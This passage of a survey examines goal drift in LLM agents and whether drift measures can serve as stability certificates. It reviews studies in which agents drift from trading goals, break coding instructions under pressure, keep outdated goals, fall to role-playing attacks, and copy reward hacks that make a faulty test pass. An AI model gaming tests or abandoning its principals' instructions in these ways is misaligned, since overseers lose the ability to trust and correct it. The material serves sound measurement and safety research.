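The drift score compares each run with a run without pressure. If the agent puts 80% of its available money into the right shares without pressure and 60% with it, the score is 0.2. When the prompt only stated the goal, final scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal. Telling the agent to pursue its goal and completely ignore the other one nearly eliminated this drift.

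The score is a poor candidate for a Lyapunov function because it adds up investments over the whole run. Suppose an agent receives the same amount of money each quarter. If it buys the wrong shares for 10 quarters and the right ones for the next 20, it ends with a score of 0.33. If it buys the right shares for 27 quarters and the wrong ones for the last 3, it ends with a better score, 0.1, even though it has abandoned its goal.

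The score also counts any difference in the agent's favour as zero before averaging over runs. If half the runs are 0.1 better than the comparison and half are 0.1 worse, the average difference is zero, but the drift score is 0.05.

In another test, the agent had instructions to pursue profit for a while as a means to reducing emissions, and then return to the emissions goal. When it had to switch back, more than 95% of its portfolio was in the wrong shares. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought wrong shares after the switch, but after the longest profit phases it failed to sell a few that it already held. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. Failing to sell the wrong shares was generally a bigger problem than buying them.

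To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with meaningless text of the same length. Drift was much lower, so a long transcript alone was not enough to cause it. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with nonsense, drift increased with the amount of nonsense. This suggests that agents copy patterns from their own transcripts, though most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant. If the explanation is right, an early error makes later errors more likely, whereas a certificate requires a quantity that never increases.

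### Recovering from another agent's mistakes

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the trading test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. They scored the portfolio at each step instead of adding up the whole run, so an agent that recovered could return to a score of zero. After 30 steps of pressure, all the newer models scored zero apart from small fluctuations.

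The researchers then took a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted for 30 steps and asked each newer model to continue it for 10 more under the same pressure. An agent's transcript is part of its state, so inheriting this one pushes the agent away from its goal without changing its weights. Qwen3 and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift and usually increased it. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason before answering generally recognised the right goal but did not fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently.

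In a harder version of the test, GPT-4o mini pursued the temporary goal for 32 steps and then had 10 steps to switch back. When the newer models took over, only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero drift within 10 steps. Most of the others spent new money on the right shares but kept the wrong ones they had inherited.

This is the closest any of these experiments comes to testing whether an agent recovers after a push. It can't establish how large a push an agent can recover from, because every model in the pressure test inherited the same transcript, so the test covered only one size of push. Ten steps may also be too few to distinguish slow recovery from none.

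Recovery also depended on the task. In a simulated emergency room, the system prompt told agents to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while deaths and messages from administrators pushed them to treat the sickest first. After inheriting GPT-4o mini's transcript from the pressure test, every newer model except Qwen3 recovered. Menon and colleagues suspect that sorting a queue is easier than managing a portfolio. Performance on a simpler test, which measured whether models obeyed the system prompt when a user contradicted it, did not predict recovery. Qwen3 was among the best on that test but among the worst at recovering from an inherited transcript.

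A score above zero can also have different causes. An agent that keeps inherited shares may have lost its goal, or it may have misunderstood what the goal requires. GPT-5 mini recovered fully only when the prompt stated that the whole budget included shares it already held. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) similarly distinguishes an agent whose goal has disappeared from its working text from one that still has the goal but has lost track of which object it concerns. These failures need different repairs, and a single drift score can't show which one occurred.

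Some failures are also too rare or too sudden for averages to describe well. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, discusses Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business over more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes fell into a loop of failure, from which it rarely recovered.

### Drift towards values from training

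An agent may move away from its instructions because its training gave it other tendencies. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 12 programming tasks in a row and an instruction that favoured one value over another. Comments in the code argued for the other value. For each pair of values, the instruction favoured one value in ten runs and the other value in another ten.

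In one test, the instruction was to save time by using a stored login instead of checking credentials again before sensitive operations. The comments contained arguments for more security. GPT-5 mini followed the instruction at first, but by the ninth task it broke the instruction in every run. When the instruction favoured security and the comments favoured speed, the model almost always obeyed the instruction. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 rarely broke either instruction.

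GPT-5 mini's drift from its owner's instruction rose from 0 to 1, although the agent improved when measured by the security of the payment software. A certificate has to use the reference goal, which here is the instruction, but the agent seems to have been moving towards a different target, like the learner whose feedback target was 3 when its owners wanted 0. Agents do not always drift towards safer behaviour, since Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from an instruction to protect users' privacy.

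Pressure also increased violations. When the instruction favoured useful data over privacy, GPT-5 mini went from no violations without the comments to nearly constant violations with them. In another test, violations increased even without comments, but a language model that looked for deliberate violations found none. The agents may have failed to follow the instruction, so a rising violation rate doesn't always mean that the goal has changed.

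An agent can also hold on to a goal for too long. Menon and colleagues had models pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed the goal in the system prompt to emissions. Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the GPT and Gemini models switched at once. They did not announce the change in a new message, so some models may not have noticed it. Still, the models that did not switch would have received a perfect drift score if it were based on the old goal.

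### Why low entropy does not mean alignment

Some researchers have proposed a general measure of drift that could work for any task. Fadli (2025), in *Entropy-Based Measurement of Value Drift and Alignment Work in Large Language Models*, uses "ethical entropy", which measures how much a model's replies to the same prompt vary between five classes:

- helpful and aligned
- helpful but misaligned
- a justified refusal
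- an unjustified refusal
- off topic

Fadli trained a classifier on 1,500 labelled replies, and it agreed with human labels 94% of the time. The experiments used 100 prompts and 100 replies to each. If p is the share of replies in a class, the entropy is the sum of −p ln p over the five classes, measured in nats. It is 0 when every reply falls in one class and reaches its maximum of ln 5, about 1.61, when the replies are spread evenly.

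Fadli compared models from four families before and after safety training, using older or less safety-trained versions where the original base model was not public. The models with less safety training ended with an average entropy of 0.70 nats, and the safety-trained ones with 0.12. Fadli reports that entropy rose by about 0.013 nats per step in the first group and hardly at all in the second, and interprets the difference as the "alignment work" needed to hold entropy down.

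The entropy of a model's answers doesn't work as a Lyapunov function for goals, because it is zero for a model that always gives harmful answers, just as it is for one that always gives good answers. The table shows a model whose answers are all either aligned or misaligned help, in different proportions.

| Share of misaligned replies | Ethical entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 10% | 0.33 |
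| 50% | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.33 |
| 100% | 0 |

Entropy falls at every stage as a model goes from half misaligned to completely misaligned. It can also be high when the variation is harmless. A model that helps with a borderline request half the time and politely refuses the other half has an entropy of 0.69, about the average for the less trained models, even though both responses are acceptable. Low entropy therefore shows that a model behaves consistently, but not whether that behaviour is aligned.

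The share of misaligned replies would be a better choice, since it is lowest only when no replies are misaligned. It would still depend on the classifier and measure replies rather than goals.

The reported rate of increase is also doubtful. Fadli assumed a constant rate for the less trained models and simulated 1,000 steps, but at 0.013 nats per step, entropy would reach its ceiling after about 124 steps. In one case study, a chatbot's entropy rose from 0.32 to 0.68 over 500 interactions, or only about 0.0007 per interaction.

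Fadli also proposes an alarm that goes off when entropy changes by more than 0.001 between measurements of 50 replies each. If all 50 replies fall in one class in the first measurement and 49 do in the next, entropy rises by about 0.1, a hundred times the threshold. The alarm would go off constantly if the model's replies varied at all.

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) combines 12 measures, such as how consistently an agent uses its tools, into an Agent Stability Index. The index compares an agent with its own first 20 interactions, so an agent that has the wrong goal from the start can get a perfect score. Rath reports noticeable drift after a median of 73 interactions, but this figure is projected from a simulation rather than measured in real agents.

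### Does drift settle at a level?

If something pulls an agent back as it drifts, its drift should level off, as the earlier error did near 0.1. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, looked for this pattern in conversations. They used GPT-4.1 as an imperfect stand-in for a model that keeps to its goal. At each turn, they measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the tested model's predictions for the next words and GPT-4.1's.

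In one task, models had to rewrite a passage for eight turns. Each version had to be three bullet points in a formal style, while new instructions asked for a chattier tone and personal anecdotes. In another task, models played customers with fixed goals, such as exchanging a product. Divergence fluctuated around a level instead of growing without limit. In the customer task, reminding the models of their goals at turns 4 and 7 lowered average divergence by 6% to 12% and raised the scores that a language model gave their replies.

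Dongre and colleagues interpret the level as an equilibrium maintained by a restoring force. To test this, they fitted a line that uses the present divergence to predict its next change. The slopes were negative, so a fall tended to follow a high value. But this would also happen if the values were independent random numbers around a fixed average. The expected next value would always be the average, so after a value 3 above it, the expected change would be a fall of 3. In a long series of such numbers, the slope is −1 and the line explains half of the variance in the changes. For Llama 3.1 70B, Dongre and colleagues found a slope of −1.05, and the line explained 49% of the variance.

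The fit therefore can't distinguish a model that drifts and recovers from one whose divergence only fluctuates from turn to turn. For Llama 3.1 8B with reminders, the slope was −2.44, which contradicts a stable equilibrium. With that slope, a value 1 above the equilibrium would be followed by one 1.44 below it, then one 2.07 above it, so the fluctuations would grow. Such results are not surprising with only eight turns per conversation. The estimated equilibrium for Llama 3.1 70B also rose slightly with reminders, from 14.8 to 15.7, although the paper describes the shift as consistently downward.

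A level above zero could still be useful, since a certificate may guarantee only that an agent stays within a band. To show that a force holds the divergence near that level, researchers would have to push it well above the level, stop pushing and see whether it fell back. The reminders show only that people can lower the divergence from outside.

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. They converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning and style. When two copies of the same model debated, their replies moved from a shared starting region to one typical of that model. This also happened when they removed the instructions to argue for or against, and several repeated runs ended in similar places.

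These regions resemble basins of attraction, but the conversations on each topic started from the same opening statement. The experiment therefore shows that different models end up in different regions from similar starts. It doesn't test whether a model returns to its usual region after being pushed away. It also measures style and content, not the goal a model is pursuing.

Debates between different models suggest that a model's region depends partly on its partner. The models' final replies were on average 24% closer together than when each model debated itself. GPT-4.1 nano moved about two-thirds of the way towards its partners' usual regions, while Claude Haiku 4.5 moved only about a quarter of the way. If developers located a model's region by testing it alone, that location could be wrong once the model had a partner.

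### Movement along a direction inside the network

Measuring a network's activations, the numbers it computes while running, might detect drift before it affects an agent's replies. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the activations of three open models as they answered questions, both normally as an assistant and while playing 275 roles, from a consultant to a ghost. They subtracted the average for the roles from the average for normal answers and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. A model's position on this axis measures how closely it resembles its usual assistant character.

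The researchers then had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed near the assistant end during coding and writing tasks, but drifted far from it when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. The content of a user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in the tested model's next position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it moved from its previous position.

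This suggests that a model might return to its usual character as soon as the user went back to a coding question, but Lu and colleagues did not test this by changing the subject after a model had drifted. If it is true, a model's position on the axis depends more on the current message than on accumulated drift, and a user could push the model away from its usual character again at any time.

The researchers tested a way of limiting this movement. They set a minimum position along the assistant direction and, whenever the activations fell below it, added just enough of that direction to bring them back to the minimum. For example, if the minimum is 5, the method adds 2 to a position of 3 and leaves a position of 6 unchanged. With the best settings, this cut harmful replies to role-playing attacks by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four standard tests. Without protection,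 these attacks succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, so many would still succeed.

Like the barrier filters for language models, this method guarantees a limit on a number, in this case the model's distance from the assistant end of the axis. Models further from that end were more likely to answer a harmful question afterwards. But the angel and demon roles are about equally far from it, and the demon gave more harmful replies, so this distance doesn't measure how far a model is from good values. A model could also keep its calm, helpful manner while working towards the wrong goal.

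### Cheating that spreads between agents

An agent that keeps its goal when tested alone may lose it when it works with others. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. They were told not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass. Most experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone.

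Agents working in teams could read a record of their teammates' code submissions, which were marked as accepted if they passed the tests. When the record contained an accepted submission that cheated, 94% of the agents who saw it also cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. The weights were the same throughout, and every agent had the same rule against cheating.

Acceptance had a large effect, but rejection only partly prevented cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but 1 of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then saw these cheats in the record still cheated. With no cheat to copy, 30 of 68 agents cheated after being told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 agents that were not told this.

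Vaid also arranged agents in networks of 256, where each saw the code of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 planted ones were always honest. On one problem, when the honest agents gave no warnings, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of agents without one. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread of cheating depends heavily on the task.

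The gap between 44% and 2% is weaker evidence of copying than the results of the team experiments. Apart from the planted cheater's neighbours, Vaid did not randomly assign which agents had cheating neighbours. Some agents also cheated before any of their neighbours had. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, without having been shown a cheat.

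Some of the experiments tested whether the effect lasted once the cheat was no longer visible. When agents moved on to a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Starting a new conversation therefore seems to remove most of the effect, even with the first agent's notes.

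These results limit what a certificate for a single agent can cover. A certificate that Luna cheats at most 10% of the time would have been correct when Luna worked alone but badly wrong when it worked in a team. Teammates' work is an outside influence on a single agent, and the certificate holds only if it allows for every outside influence that might occur. Developers could instead treat the team and its record as one system, as joint Lyapunov functions do, but the proof would have to cover how the agents influence each other.

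Developers can also control what enters the record. Vaid suggests marking code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. When honest agents in the networks posted warnings about the faulty test, 12% of agents, rather than 30%, cheated after three rounds. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat. In teams, 82% of agents that saw an accepted cheat still cheated after a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

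### A candidate that has not failed yet

Measurements can disprove a certificate. A Lyapunov function must never rise in the region it covers, so one clear increase there is enough to reject it. GPT-5 mini's rising violation rate rules out any certificate under which violations could not increase in those conditions. If the quantity can rise by chance, as a supermartingale can, researchers have to show that it rises on average. They also have to keep the reference goal fixed.

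Observing no increase supports a much weaker conclusion. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought no wrong shares in 240 runs of the switching test. If those runs were a random sample, one could be 95% confident that the failure rate under the same conditions was below about 1.2%. But when Arike and colleagues had it continue a transcript written by GPT-4o mini, it bought wrong shares. The original runs included no transcripts of that kind, so no statistical calculation based on them could have covered this case.

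In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. That is good evidence of how it behaves on these problems, but Vaid also cites Hu and colleagues (2026), who found that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5 did. The difference between the two Claude results could come from the models or from the tasks.

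More runs can't close this gap completely, because a language model has too many possible states. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible texts of ten tokens, and agents work with transcripts of 100,000 tokens or more. Random variation can also easily hide slow drift in runs as short as 30 steps. A proof has to cover all states and steps at once, using a description of how the agent changes.

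Experiments can still supply numbers for such a proof. Researchers could give an agent transcripts with different amounts of drift, remove the pressure, and use Menon and colleagues' score to measure how much drift remains after each step. If each step removed at least a fixed share of the drift and ordinary work added only a limited amount, the earlier bound for contractions would apply. The bound would hold only while that share and that limit stayed accurate, so researchers would have to measure both again whenever the agent's model, tools or teammates changed.
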